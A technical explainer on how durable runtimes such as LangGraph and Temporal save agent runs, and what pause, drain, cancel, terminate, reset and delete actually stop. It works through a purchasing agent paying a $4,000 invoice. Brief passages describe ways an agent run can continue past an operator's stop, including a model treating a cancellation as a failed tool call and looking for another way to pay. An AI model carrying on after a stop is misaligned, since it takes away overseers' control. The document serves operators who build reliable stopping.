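# Pausing or terminating an AI agent's run in durable runtimes

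## How a durable runtime saves an agent's run and continues it

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model choose its next action. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) describes the program as a loop in which it observes its environment, queries the model for an action, carries out that action, and checks from the result whether any work remains. The action can be a tool call, which is a request to another service such as a mail server or a bank, or code that the model has just written. Each round adds to the program's state, which consists of the conversation so far, the results of earlier calls, and the steps still to come. The next model call depends on that state, so an agent that has lost it cannot continue. A run is one execution of the program from start to end.

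Most programs keep their state in the memory of a running process. Killing the process erases that state, which is why it has long been a workable way to stop a program. A durable runtime is software that records a run's progress in lasting storage, so that the run can continue after the process executing it ends. LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, does this for agents. So does Temporal, a system for long-running business processes on which developers now also build agents. Both are designed to make interruptions harmless. They recover from a killed process as they would from any other fault, so a person who wants to stop the agent needs another way to do it.

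From here on, the example is a purchasing agent that compares offers from several suppliers, emails the one it chooses, and pays that supplier's $4,000 invoice.

The most obvious reason to make such a run durable is that machines crash. If the machine reboots, everything in process memory is lost, and if it fails for good, its local files are lost too. An agent that started again from nothing would compare the suppliers a second time, perhaps pick a different one, and send another email. The run may also have to wait for a person. The company may want a manager to approve the payment, and the manager may not look at the request until Monday. Some tasks also take a long time. Chowdhury and Bhushan's *Build long-running AI agents with LangGraph memory, checkpointers, and stores* describes an agent that helps with a software migration over days or weeks. It also points out that the storage has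 to be of the right kind. LangGraph can keep its saved state in the application's own memory, which is handy for testing, but that state is lost when the application stops, while state saved in a database is kept.

### Snapshots and event logs

Between steps, LangGraph saves a snapshot of all the state it manages. Each snapshot is called a checkpoint, and execution can continue from it. In an example from LangChain's documentation, a two-step program leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each step. The purchasing agent has three steps, so it would leave five by the time it finished. The fourth would hold the chosen supplier, the text of the email, and a note that the payment comes next. To continue from there, the runtime loads that state and starts the payment step, regardless of how the state came about. Steps after the checkpoint run again, including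 any model calls, and a model may answer the same question differently the second time.

Temporal instead keeps a log, which its documentation calls the event history, as a complete record of everything that has happened in a run. To send the email, the agent's main program issues a command to a central service, which writes an event into the history. A worker (a process that runs the developer's code) then sends the email and reports the result, which is also added to the history. After a crash, a worker runs the main program again from the top, using this record. When the program asks for the email, it gets the recorded result, and the email isn't sent again. The history holds no result for the payment, so when the program reaches that step, a worker carries it out. This procedure is called replay, and other vendors use it too. Mistral AI's *Events*, a page about the company's workflow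 product, describes how finished steps are read back in the same way.

Replay works only if the program takes the same path every time. For this reason, *Basic concepts*, Amazon's guide to durable functions on AWS Lambda, warns developers against reading the clock or drawing random numbers outside a recorded step. A language model's answers can also vary between calls, so they must be logged too. Replay then uses the logged answers without calling the model.

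Balakrishnan and colleagues doubt that agents fit this scheme, because systems like Temporal expect the developer to set the order of steps in advance and write an undo for each. The objection about order looks too strong. An agent's loop of asking the model, doing what it answers and repeating is a fixed program, and with the answers recorded it replays like any other. The objection about undos is more convincing, since no developer has written an undo for an action the model has just improvised.

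Other products roughly resemble these two. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) groups Temporal with Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions, which also replays code, and with DBOS, which stores workflow state in a database. Anthropic's hosted service for agents keeps an append-only log of each session but doesn't rerun a program from the start. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, when the loop that calls the model crashes, a new copy fetches the log and continues from the last event.

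### A run without a process

While the purchasing agent waits for its manager, nothing needs to run. AWS's Lambda service saves the log and stops the execution. When the wait ends, it restarts the function from the beginning and fills in the stored results. The customer pays no compute charge in between. *Lambda durable functions* gives the maximum length of such a run as one year, but a single invocation can last at most fifteen minutes, so a year-long run is a chain of short processes with gaps that may last weeks. A LangGraph program can also interrupt itself to ask for outside input, and LangChain says it then waits indefinitely until someone resumes it.

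*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) carries the separation further. Agents usually run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that takes up memory even when idle. The TenonAgent system removes the sandbox between actions when the host runs short of memory, and rebuilds it when the next action is due. The paper defines the agent as the controller's saved state and a lasting workspace, so the agent keeps its identity while the sandbox is absent. The system must commit a valid recovery record before it removes the sandbox, and it keeps the sandbox if the agent depends on anything that exists only there, such as an open shell.

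The purchasing agent may therefore not appear in a list of running processes on Saturday, although its run is still open and will continue on Monday. Over the weekend, the run is stored as rows in a database until something resumes it. The trigger may be a timer, the manager's approval, a message from a remote service, or a worker that polls for pending jobs.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint may not save everything an agent's run depends on. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts twelve systems by what they restore. LangGraph restores the framework's own state (messages, progress and pending steps) but not files. Coding agents such as Cline and Claude Code restore project files, typically from file snapshots or a hidden Git repository, but generally not running programs. Services such as E2B restore the most, because they copy a virtual machine's disk and memory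 together, including running processes. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that one E2B checkpoint took about 1.07 seconds, during which the agent could not respond. A lighter-weight method, which copies the files and repeats earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds for a restore, about half of it spent repeating those actions.

Even a full copy of the machine leaves out everything beyond the machine. Wu and colleagues model this as an outside world, *W*, which contains remote services, payment systems, mailboxes and the lasting effects of what the agent has already done. Restoring a checkpoint does not roll back *W*. A restore at time *t* therefore combines the covered components as they were at the checkpoint, the uncovered ones in whatever state they happen to be in, and *W* as it is at *t*. If someone restores the purchasing agent to the checkpoint before the email, the agent's state has no record of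 the email, but the supplier still has it in the inbox.

That email is an external effect, a change outside the runtime that restoring a checkpoint does not undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents keep memory and state, treats consistency across such effects as harder to achieve than replay or rollback.

Credentials are often stored outside the checkpoint too, in some systems on purpose. Anthropic keeps certain access tokens in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when the agent calls a tool, so code written by the model never has access to them. This is sound security practice, but it also means that deleting a sandbox does not revoke the tokens.

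Then there is in-flight work: a tool call or task that had begun when the stop came and has not finished. The runtime's own records cannot settle how far it got. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that completes its job and crashes just before reporting it. The history shows no completion, so the service hands the job out again, and if the job was a payment the customer may pay twice. Nor can the service tell that a worker has crashed; it waits for a timeout and assumes so. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that a machine cut off from the network can look dead and reappear later, in which case the first attempt may still be under way when the second begins. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, counts an effect as having happened once it commits, even if the acknowledgement gets lost on the way back. (Frameworks disagree on the wider matter of whether finished work should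 run again on resumption.)

The usual remedy is to make the operation idempotent, so that performing it several times has the same result as performing it once. Payment companies do this by having the client attach a key to each request and ignoring any second request with the same key. Adyen, one such company, guarantees in *API idempotency* that a client can resend a timed-out payment and produce only one charge. The payment company prevents the duplicate, but the runtime has to send the same key on every retry. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the run and the step. This combination stays the same across retries but changes from one run to the next. If someone ends the purchasing agent's run and starts a new one for the same invoice, the new run would send a different key, and the payment company would have no reason to treat the payment as a duplicate.

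Developers can also limit the number of attempts. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* says retries are unlimited by default; a limit of one attempt ensures that the step happens at most once, and possibly never. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes a similar choice for each step. By default, AWS starts a step's code without waiting for confirmation that the start was recorded, so a badly timed crash could leave a payment under way with no trace in the log. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews a range of systems that offer guarantees about external effects and concludes that each needed an explicit measure beyond a log or a local transaction, such as an idempotent service or a compensating action. The paper also describes a stricter recovery procedure, in which an unknown outcome blocks automatic replay until a check with the outside system provides enough evidence.

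### The moment of the stop

Suppose the purchasing agent has sent its email, and a worker has just sent the payment request but has not received a reply. An operator notices that the agent has picked the wrong supplier and stops it. At that moment, the state of the agent's run is spread across several places.

| What exists | Where | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, chosen supplier, next step | The runtime's database, as a checkpoint or an event log | Complete up to the email |
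| Record of the payment step | The same database | No result yet |
| Worker waiting for the reply | Memory of some machine | Alive, or cut off |
| Downloaded offers | The sandbox or workspace disk | Probably outside the checkpoint |
| The email | The supplier's mailbox | Beyond recall |
| The $4,000 payment request | The network, or the payment provider | Unknown |
| Access token for the provider | A vault | Still valid |
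| Retry timer, pending approvals, scheduled jobs | The runtime's server or other programs | Ready to fire |

The operator's command determines how much of this changes. A pause leaves the run open so that someone can continue it. A cancel is a request to end, which the run's own code can handle, delay or ignore. A terminate forces the run into a terminal state, a recorded status after which the run makes no further progress, and its code cannot react. The data can remain even then. AWS keeps the history and checkpoints of an ended run for fourteen days unless the developer sets another period. No command to the runtime recalls the email or, by itself, tells the payment provider to refuse the request.

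The operator's screen now shows the agent as stopped, but the agent may not be shut down, because it could still be started again. The retry timer could restart it if the operator's command left the timer running. The manager could restart it by approving a request that has been in a queue since Friday. A colleague could see an unfinished purchase and resume it, or another program with permission to call the runtime could restart the agent.

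## What stopping a run does in LangGraph

What a stop leaves in storage determines whether anyone can restart the purchasing agent in LangGraph. A LangGraph program is a graph whose nodes are functions that each do one piece of the work. The purchasing agent has one node to compare the offers, one to send the email, and one to pay the invoice. LangGraph has no single stop command, but the developer can build pauses into the program, and an operator can stop it from outside or delete what it has saved.

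### What LangGraph stores

LangGraph executes a graph in supersteps. In each superstep it runs every node that is due, in parallel if there are several, and saves a checkpoint at the end. If an agent asked three suppliers for prices at once, with one node for each, all three nodes would run in the same superstep, with no checkpoint between them. But LangGraph also saves each node's output as soon as that node finishes, in what LangChain calls pending writes. If one request failed, a resumed run would reuse the two saved answers and repeat only the failed request. Pending writes serve only this kind of recovery, so taking the agent back to an earlier point requires a full checkpoint.

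Each checkpoint belongs to a thread, which the calling program identifies with a `thread_id`. LangGraph looks up saved state by this identifier and cannot save or resume a run without it. One thread can hold the state of many successive runs. In the examples in LangChain's *Checkpointers*, each checkpoint lists the nodes still to run in its `next` field, which is empty once the graph has finished. After the purchasing agent has sent its email, `next` would contain the payment node.

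A program that calls the graph on an existing thread has several options:

- It can send new input. LangGraph adds this to the stored state and does not clear the thread.
- It can send no input (`None` in Python, `null` in JavaScript). LangGraph then continues with the unfinished nodes, or returns the saved result if there are none.
- It can name an earlier checkpoint by its `checkpoint_id`. LangGraph then runs everything after that checkpoint again.

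Someone could therefore resume a completed purchase from the checkpoint before the payment, and LangGraph would run the payment node again. The caller can also edit the state before continuing, for example to correct the supplier's name. The edit creates a new checkpoint and leaves the old one unchanged, so the version with the wrong supplier stays in the thread and a run can still start from it.

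The durability mode, which the caller sets for each execution, determines how much of a run's state is in storage when it stops. In `sync` mode, LangGraph writes each checkpoint before the next step starts. In `async` mode, it writes while the next step is running, so a crash can lose the latest checkpoint. In `exit` mode, it writes only when execution ends, whether in success, an error or a pause for human input, so a crash during the first run on a thread leaves no record of that thread. LangChain says that in the JavaScript version, later steps can begin before the writes in `sync` mode finish, so a crash can lose recent checkpoints in that mode too.

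LangGraph keeps checkpoints indefinitely by default. On LangChain's hosted server, threads do not expire unless someone configures a time limit. With the open-source library and a database, checkpoints accumulate, and LangChain suggests that developers add a scheduled job to delete old ones. A purchasing agent stopped in March may therefore still be resumable in October and could then make its payment.

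### Pauses inside the program

A developer who wants a manager to approve the payment can call `interrupt()` inside the payment node. This raises an exception, which code normally uses to report an error. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the state, and returns the question for the manager to the calling program. To continue, a program calls the graph with the same `thread_id` and `Command(resume=...)`. The `resume` value is the manager's answer, which `interrupt()` returns to the node.

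LangChain explains that when a run resumes, the interrupted node restarts from its beginning, so any code before the `interrupt()` call runs again. The purchasing agent sends its email in a separate node that already has a checkpoint, so the approval doesn't trigger another email. If the developer had put the email before the approval request in the same node, the supplier would get a second email on Monday.

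The use of an exception also creates a way for the pause to fail. If the call is inside a block of code that catches every error, the block catches the interrupt as well, and the exception never reaches LangGraph. The node then carries on without an answer. LangChain warns developers about this, but it is an easy mistake to make in an agent. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* recommends catching errors from a failed tool call inside the node, so that the model can see what went wrong and try again. A developer who follows that advice with a catch-all block, around a tool that contains an `interrupt()`, has disabled the approval step. (LangGraph's own retry and error-handling features let the exception through.)

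Static breakpoints avoid this problem because they stop the run between nodes. The developer lists nodes under `interrupt_before` or `interrupt_after` when preparing the graph for execution, and LangGraph stops before or after those nodes. Calling the graph again with no input continues the run until the next breakpoint. LangChain intends breakpoints for debugging and recommends `interrupt()` for human approval.

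The reason for that recommendation is that programs also use a call with no input to continue a run after a crash. A recovery job that continued every unfinished thread this way each night would take the purchasing agent past a breakpoint and into the payment. At an `interrupt()`, the same call should stop again, because LangGraph checks for a stored answer when it reaches that line and finds none.

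### Killing and draining the process

Killing the process stops the agent's code at once and leaves the last checkpoint LangGraph wrote. In `sync` mode, if the operator kills the purchasing agent after it has emailed the supplier, the thread shows the chosen supplier and a payment still to make. In `exit` mode, the thread doesn't even show the email, although the supplier has received it.

A kill during the payment is worse, because the next attempt may pay a second time. In *Fault tolerance*, LangChain advises developers to treat a missing record as an unknown outcome and to check with the payment provider before doing anything else. The library doesn't make this check itself, so a call with no input starts the payment node again unless the developer has written code to check first.

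LangGraph also offers a gentler stop, which LangChain calls graceful shutdown or draining, starting with version 1.2 of the Python library and 1.4 of the JavaScript one. The program that starts the graph passes in a control object, and any part of the application can call `request_drain()` on it. LangGraph then finishes the current superstep, saves a checkpoint, and reports that it has drained. Calling the graph again with no input resumes the run. LangChain designed this for machines that have to shut down without losing work, for example during a software update.

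A drain never cuts off work that has already started. If the payment node is running when the request arrives, the payment goes ahead. If the node is failing and has a retry policy, LangGraph also makes the remaining attempts. The JavaScript defaults allow up to three attempts in total, with waits of about half a second and one second between them. The attempts themselves can take much longer, because they have no time limit unless the developer sets one. The developer can also write a node to check whether someone has requested a drain and, if so, skip its work.

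A drain therefore helps the operator who has just noticed the wrong supplier only if they request it before the payment node starts. When a run must stop by a certain time, LangChain recommends combining the drain with a timeout and task cancellation. A drain request also doesn't normally carry over to the call that continues the thread, because LangChain's *RunControl* tells developers to create a new control object for every run.

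### Cancelling a run on the hosted server

LangChain's Agent Server, a hosted service that runs LangGraph agents, has a separate cancel command. The server creates a run record for every call that executes the graph. If the purchasing agent stops for approval and later continues, the purchase has two run records on the same thread.

The cancel command has two options. The default, `interrupt`, is unrelated to the `interrupt()` function. It stops the worker executing the run and marks the run record as `interrupted`. LangChain says this option deletes nothing and recommends it for anyone who may want to resume from a checkpoint. The other option, `rollback`, also stops the worker, but then deletes the run record and every checkpoint the run created. The thread returns to its state before the run began.

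Neither option takes effect immediately. By default, the server replies as soon as it accepts the request. In the code examples in LangChain's *How to cancel a run*, the status can still be `pending` or `running` then. If the operator adds `wait=True`, the server replies only after the run has stopped. This is safer when the next step is a payment, because the default reply doesn't show that the worker has finished.

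The command works on pending and running runs and returns an error for any others. An agent waiting for its manager's approval is no longer executing, so the operator probably has nothing to cancel. To prevent a later approval from resuming the agent, the operator would have to delete the thread or withdraw the approval request. In an emergency, one command can cancel all active runs across every thread in a deployment. The operator has to select `all`, because the `running` filter does not match runs still in the queue.

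A new request on the same thread can also stop a run, but by default the server queues the new message and handles it after the current run, according to LangChain's *Enqueue concurrent*. If a user types "stop, that's the wrong supplier" while the agent is working, the agent may have paid before the server handles the message. Developers can instead choose `reject`, which refuses the new message, `interrupt`, which halts the current run and starts on the message, or `rollback`, which also undoes the current run in storage before starting on the message. With `interrupt`, the agent runs again at once with the user's message as its input, and the model decides what to do about it. LangChain offers these strategies only on the server, not in the open-source library.

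A message waiting in the queue has its own run record, so if an operator cancels only the active run, the server presumably starts the next one. LangChain's bulk-cancellation example passes the identifiers of both runs.

### The purchasing agent after each stop

On Friday, the agent reaches the `interrupt()` in its payment node. The thread now holds four checkpoints. The last one contains the chosen supplier and lists the payment as the next step. The supplier has already received the email, but the payment provider has received nothing. A single call with the thread's identifier and the manager's answer continues the run.

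The manager approves on Monday, which creates a second run record. The worker sends the payment request. The operator then notices the mistake and cancels with the default option, and the record changes to `interrupted`. The four checkpoints remain, and the payment is still listed as the next step because the node never finished. Meanwhile, the provider may be processing the $4,000. If somebody continues the thread, LangGraph restarts the payment node from the beginning.

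With `rollback`, the server deletes Monday's run and returns the thread to its state on Friday, before that run. By LangChain's description, the agent should then be waiting for approval again, and a second approval would continue it. LangChain recommends `rollback` for anyone who wants to "fully discard a run and its effects". This can only mean effects on the thread, because *Fault tolerance* places payments and emails outside the checkpoint boundary. The operator therefore loses the record of Monday's run even though the provider still has the payment request.

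Deleting the thread removes all of its checkpoints and pending writes, Friday's included. When the server deletes a thread because its time limit has passed, it removes the run records too. It leaves the traces in LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service, because LangChain's *How Thread TTL Works with the "Delete" Strategy* places them in a separate system with its own retention rules. This may explain a puzzle in a forum post, *LangSmith Tracing Thread Management*, whose author had deleted threads and still saw them in the LangSmith interface. (A reply guessed at a caching problem instead.)

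The operator could use the traces to find out which supplier to contact. The agent's long-term memory can also survive. LangGraph keeps it in a separate store that all threads can share, and by default its entries do not expire. If the agent had saved the wrong supplier there as preferred, it could find that entry during a new run on a new thread and choose the same supplier again.

Deleting a thread removes data, and LangChain does not describe it as a way to stop running code. A process that is still working on the purchase has the state in its own memory, so it could finish the payment and perhaps even save a new checkpoint under the same identifier. The operator should therefore cancel the run, wait for confirmation, and then delete the thread. LangChain's Agent Protocol, a specification for programs that serve agents, similarly requires a pending run to be cancelled before it can be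 deleted.

A time limit is a poor substitute for deleting the thread by hand. By default, the server checks for expired threads only every five minutes, and a new deletion limit does not apply to existing threads. LangChain's documentation is also inconsistent about when the countdown begins. The configuration guide says it starts when the limit is applied and continues regardless of activity, while *How Thread TTL Works* (updated in February 2026) says it restarts with every new run or checkpoint. If the second account is right, a thread that something keeps calling would never expire. The `keep_latest` setting deletes old checkpoints but preserves the most recent one, which a program needs to continue the run.

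| Command | Does agent code still run? | What stays in storage | Call that continues the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `interrupt()` in a node | No, the node stops at that line | All checkpoints | `Command(resume=...)` on the same thread |
| Static breakpoint | No, execution stops between nodes | All checkpoints | A call with no input |
| Drain | Yes, until the current superstep ends | All checkpoints | A call with no input |
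| Killing the process | No | Whatever the durability mode had written | A call with no input, if a checkpoint exists |
| Server cancellation, `interrupt` | Until the worker stops | Run record and checkpoints | A new call on the thread, from the latest or an earlier checkpoint |
| Server cancellation, `rollback` | Until the worker stops | Only what the thread held before that run | None for the cancelled run, but an earlier pause can continue |
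| New request with the `interrupt` strategy | Yes, on the new request | The thread's checkpoints | The new request starts the agent again |
| Deleting the thread | Possibly, since deletion only removes data | Traces and long-term memory | None |

### Whether any stop is final

Deleting the thread removes everything that LangGraph could continue from, and a `rollback` does the same if the cancelled run was the first on its thread. A copy of the thread or a backup of the database could still restore the state. Killing the process also leaves nothing to continue from if LangGraph has not yet saved a checkpoint on the thread, as during a first run in `exit` mode. After any other stop, one call can continue the thread.

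Deletion does not prevent the agent from repeating the purchase either. Anyone can start a new thread with the same request, and the agent will begin again by comparing the offers. The idempotency key determines whether the provider would recognise the second payment as a duplicate. LangChain's example builds the key from the order number, which stays the same in a new run, unlike the run-based key that Temporal suggests.

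The open-source library also has no status for a thread that should stay stopped. *Checkpointers* lists the fields of a saved state, including the data, the next nodes, the time of saving, and any errors or interrupts, but none marks the thread as closed. A thread that an operator stopped because of a wrong supplier can look the same as one whose machine lost power at that point. On the next call to either thread, LangGraph continues the unfinished nodes if the call has no new input, and adds any new message to the saved conversation. To keep the agent stopped, an application has to maintain its own list of closed threads and check it before every call.

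## What stopping a run does in Temporal

Unlike LangGraph, Temporal keeps a lasting record that a run is closed. Once an operator terminates the purchasing agent's run, that run makes no further progress. The purchase can still continue if a worker finishes a payment it has already started, or if someone has Temporal build a new run from the old one's history.

### How a run makes progress

Developers using Temporal split a program into a workflow and activities. The workflow is the main part, which sets the order of the steps. Each activity is a function that does one piece of work, such as sending the email. In an agent, the loop is the workflow, and every call to the model or a tool is an activity. Temporal's *Durable Digest* announces a plugin that makes this split automatically for Deep Agents, LangChain's toolkit for building agents.

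The developer's workers collect jobs from a task queue on Temporal's server. A reply in the forum thread *Restarting Terminated, timed out, and canceled workflows representing cron jobs* describes how a run begins. The server creates and saves the run, then puts a workflow task on the queue. A worker takes the task, runs the workflow code until the code has to wait for something, and sends back a list of commands. The run's history now holds four events: the start of the run, and the scheduling, start and completion of the first task.

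The server also queues each activity as a task. When a worker reports the result, the server queues a new workflow task so that the code can continue. Any worker can take that task, because replay rebuilds the program's state.

Temporal's stop commands mostly work by changing which tasks the server hands out. They have much less effect on a task a worker has already taken.

Each run has its own run ID and a workflow ID, such as `invoice-4471`, which later runs can share. Other programs can send the run three kinds of message. A signal goes into the history, and the sender doesn't wait for an answer. An update can also change the run's state, but the sender gets a reply from the code. A query returns the code's current state. The manager's approval would probably arrive as a signal or an update.

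### Workflow Pause

Workflow Pause holds one run until somebody unpauses it. In July 2026, Temporal's *Workflow Pause* listed the feature as pre-release. Customers of Temporal Cloud, the company's hosted service, needed an invitation to use it. Companies running their own server needed version 1.30.0 or later, with the feature switched on. Temporal's *Changelog* (2026) has entries up to 17 November, and none announces a wider release, though this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

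During a pause, the server hands out no new workflow or activity tasks, including activity retries. The history records who paused the run and why. The pause doesn't interrupt an activity attempt that a worker has already started, so the attempt can succeed, fail or time out as usual. The server records the outcome, and the workflow code processes it after the pause. If the operator pauses the purchasing agent one second after the payment request goes out, the payment can still go through.

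Temporal doesn't indicate when all such attempts have finished. The operator can list the run's pending activities with `temporal workflow describe` and check them one by one. An empty list doesn't prove that the attempts have finished, because the server stops waiting for an attempt when its time limit passes, and the worker may still be executing it.

The server accepts signals during a pause but rejects updates and queries, so whether the manager can approve the payment depends on how the developer built the approval step. If it uses an update, the approval fails and the manager has to try again later. If it uses a signal, the history stores the approval, and the code acts on it as soon as someone unpauses the run. Suppose an operator pauses the agent on Saturday because of the wrong supplier, the manager approves the payment on Monday, and a colleague unpauses the run on Tuesday to take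 a closer look. The agent would then make the payment. The colleague may have unpaused the run because the server was rejecting queries, although they could have read the event history while it was paused.

Timers keep running during a pause, as do the time limits on activities and on the whole run. If the agent gives the manager three days to answer, the deadline will pass during a four-day pause, and the code will handle the expired timer when the run resumes. A run with an overall time limit could presumably time out and close while paused.

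The server records a cancel request during a pause, but it too takes effect only after the unpause. An operator who cancels a paused agent must therefore unpause it before it can end in an orderly way. If an approval is also pending, the workflow's code may determine whether the payment starts before the cancellation takes effect. Terminate still works immediately during a pause.

Pausing a run doesn't pause its child workflows, which are separate runs that it has started, or schedules, which start new runs at set times. A paused run still counts as active when a schedule checks for overlapping runs. An operator can use one command to cancel or terminate every run that matches a search, but has to pause runs one at a time.

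Other products use "pause" to mean something else. Hatchet, a competing workflow system, added a pause in August 2026. *Announcing Workflow Pause, Viewer Roles, and more* (2026) explains that it queues new runs, up to a time limit, while current runs continue. An operator who used it because an agent had chosen the wrong supplier would delay the next purchase while the current one went ahead.

### Activity Pause

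Activity Pause stops the retries of one activity, such as the payment, while the rest of the run continues. Temporal's *Activity Operations* lists it as a public preview. It can interrupt an attempt already under way only if the activity sends heartbeats, which are progress reports to the server. At the next heartbeat, the activity receives an error and can clean up before it exits. An activity that sends no heartbeats runs to its end, and if it succeeds, the workflow gets the result as normal. A payment is typically one short request with no natural point for a heartbeat, so Activity Pause would prevent a second attempt but not interrupt the first.

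The workflow code cannot detect this pause. The activity's overall time limit keeps running, and if it expires, the workflow treats the payment as failed. An agent's loop might pass that failure to the model, which could then look for another way to pay. The operator can avoid this by extending the time limit.

Activity Pause also leaves no event in the history. Temporal's web interface shows who paused the activity and when, but only until the activity completes or the run closes. Someone who later investigates why the payment was two days late would find no record of the pause.

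An operator can also reset an activity, which gives it a fresh set of attempts and lifts any pause unless the operator adds `--keep-paused`. Suppose an activity that pays a supplier has failed once, and its second attempt, which sends no heartbeats, is running when somebody resets it. Temporal says the server then rejects the second attempt's result and schedules a new attempt after the old one's time limit has passed. If the second attempt did pay the supplier, only an idempotency key would prevent a double payment.

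### Cancel

A cancel is a request for the workflow to stop. The server records the request in the history and schedules a workflow task so that the code can respond. Temporal's *Cancellation* compares a cancel to `SIGTERM`, the signal an operating system sends to ask a process to exit. The purchasing agent could respond by withdrawing its order from the supplier. A reply in *Difference between Cancel and Terminate* notes that such cleanup can take a long time, so the run may stay open for some time after the cancel.

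The code can also ignore the cancellation request. The request reaches it as an error at the point where it is waiting, and a reply in *What's the difference between a terminating a workflow or cancelling it?* explains that the code can catch this error and carry on. A developer could cause this by accident, because agent loops often catch errors from failed tool calls and pass them to the model. The same habit can disable an `interrupt()` in LangGraph. If the cancellation arrives during a tool call, such a loop could present it to the model as another failed call, and the model would then choose its next action.

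Cancelling a run also requires a worker that can execute the workflow's code. In the thread *Terminate workflow if cancelation failed*, a developer had changed a function in a way that stopped workers from continuing existing runs, so those runs could not process a cancellation either. The reply recommends terminating them, and adds that Temporal has no command that cancels a run first and terminates it if the cancellation fails. Developers who want one have to write it themselves and choose how long to wait before terminating.

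Running activities receive a cancellation only through their heartbeats. According to Temporal's *Cancellation and termination*, an activity that never sends a heartbeat runs to completion. (Local activities, which run in the same worker process as the workflow, are an exception.) A payment already under way would normally go ahead.

The final status can be misleading too. In an example from the Rust edition of Temporal's *Cancellation*, a workflow catches the cancellation, runs a cleanup activity and returns normally. Temporal then lists the run as `Completed`. The status is `Canceled` only if the code returns a cancellation error after the cleanup. An operator who cancels the purchasing agent and later sees `Completed` has to read the history to find out whether it withdrew the order or paid the invoice.

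### Terminate

Terminating closes the run on the server immediately. The server writes a final event to the history and schedules no further workflow tasks, so the code cannot react. This also works when the code is broken or no worker is available. But the agent does no cleanup, so someone else has to withdraw the order. Temporal recommends cancelling in most cases, and terminating only when a run is stuck and cannot be cancelled normally.

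That advice makes sense for a business process that the company trusts. But an operator who stops an agent may no longer trust it, and canceling leaves the cleanup to the same program. This is probably fine if the developer wrote fixed cleanup steps. If the model chooses the steps, terminating looks safer, even though a person then has to clean up.

When Temporal terminates a run, the server doesn't notify the workers, as a reply in *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* explains, and tasks in progress continue to run. Termination differs in this way from killing a process, to which Temporal likens it. Because the tasks continue, the provider may still receive and process the payment, but its result cannot appear in the history, where the termination is the last event. The outcome is clearer if the run is only waiting, as in the reply's example of a workflow that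 waits for a timer before it starts an activity. If someone terminates the run during the wait, the worker never receives the event that the timer has fired, and the activity never starts.

An operator who terminates the purchasing agent on Saturday, before the manager has approved the payment, can therefore be confident that this run won't pay. But a new run might pay if the approval program uses the `signal-with-start` command, which starts a run when none is open. The manager's approval on Monday would then begin the purchase again.

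### Child workflows

The purchasing agent might start a child workflow for each supplier to negotiate the price. Each child has a parent close policy, which determines what happens to it when the parent's run closes. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lists three values:

- `Terminate`, the default, forces the child to end.
- `Request Cancel` sends the child a cancellation request, which its code can ignore.
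- `Abandon` leaves the child running.

An answer in *Parent and child workflow close policy* adds that the reason the parent closed makes no difference.

Under the default policy, terminating the agent also ends the negotiations, and the child workflows do no cleanup either. With `Abandon`, they could keep emailing suppliers after the agent's run closes, and the operator would have to stop each one separately. Pausing the agent doesn't close its run, so it doesn't trigger the policy.

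A cancellation can also reach child workflows while the parent is still open. Temporal's *Interrupt a Workflow Execution* describes how workflow code groups operations into scopes. Cancelling a scope passes the cancellation to the activities, timers and child workflows created within it.

### Reset

A reset takes the work back to an earlier point and continues from there. Temporal intends it for runs that a bug has blocked, once the developer has fixed the bug. For `invoice-4471`, it works like this:

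1. The operator chooses an event in the history as the reset point.
2. The server terminates the current run if it is still open.
3. The server creates a new run and copies the history up to the reset point into it.
4. A worker replays the copied events with the current version of the code, then continues with new work.

Mistral AI's *Resetting Workflows* describes much the same procedure for the company's own product, where the new run keeps the old execution ID.

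The reset point has to be the start or completion of a workflow task, and the choice determines which steps the agent repeats. If the operator picks the fourth event in the history, the completion of the first workflow task, no activity has returned a result yet, so the new run would compare the offers again and email whichever supplier it chose. If they pick a point after the email, the copied history contains the email's result, and the agent doesn't send it again. If they pick a point after the manager's approval, it also contains the approval, and the agent goes straight to the payment.

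### Restarting a terminated run

Cancelling or terminating a workflow closes that run "for good", in Temporal's words, but an operator can still reset it, which creates a new run from its history. In *Can tctl workflow reset-batch work on closed workflows?*, a developer wanted to use termination, in effect, as a pause. The plan was to terminate all the runs that a faulty update had damaged, as an emergency measure, and reset some of them later. The reply confirmed that this was possible.

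Some terminated runs have no valid reset point. A reply in *Restarting Terminated, timed out, and canceled workflows representing cron jobs* gives the example of a recurring job that someone terminates before its first workflow task, so its history holds only the start and the termination. The purchasing agent would get past this stage almost immediately. The reply also warns that resetting an earlier run of a recurring job terminates the one that is open. The developer who asked the question was able to reset cancelled runs, but they cancelled or failed again, and the replies don't explain why.

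A reset copies the old history, so it is presumably possible only while Temporal keeps that history. On a self-hosted server, the default retention period is 72 hours, according to Temporal's *Self-hosted Archival setup*. The minimum is one hour, or one day if the data is replicated across clusters. Temporal Cloud customers can choose a period from 1 to 90 days, and an older post, Temporal's *introducing workflow history export*, gives the default as 30. Temporal's *Namespaces* says that the policy in force when the run closed applies. Shortening the retention period after terminating the agent therefore doesn't shorten the time in which someone could reset it.

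Terminating a purchase starts its retention period, which applies only to closed runs. A paused purchase can be resumed until someone ends it or a time limit expires, which could be months later.

Copies of the history can last longer. Temporal's archival feature copies each closed run's history to separate storage, by default within about five minutes. The feature is experimental and usually off by default. Temporal Cloud can also export histories to Amazon's S3 storage service. Temporal describes these copies as records for audits and analysis, but someone could still take the agent's original instructions from one and start a new run.

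The operator can also delete the run and its history before the retention period ends. If the run is open, the server terminates it first, then removes the data in the background. Deletion is therefore no better than termination at stopping a payment in progress. It also removes the operator's record of which supplier the agent emailed, so they should save a copy of the history first.

### The purchasing agent after each command

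On Monday, the manager approves the payment. A worker has sent the $4,000 request to the provider and is waiting for a reply when the operator notices that the request names the wrong supplier. None of Temporal's commands can recall the request, but what happens next depends on which command the operator uses.

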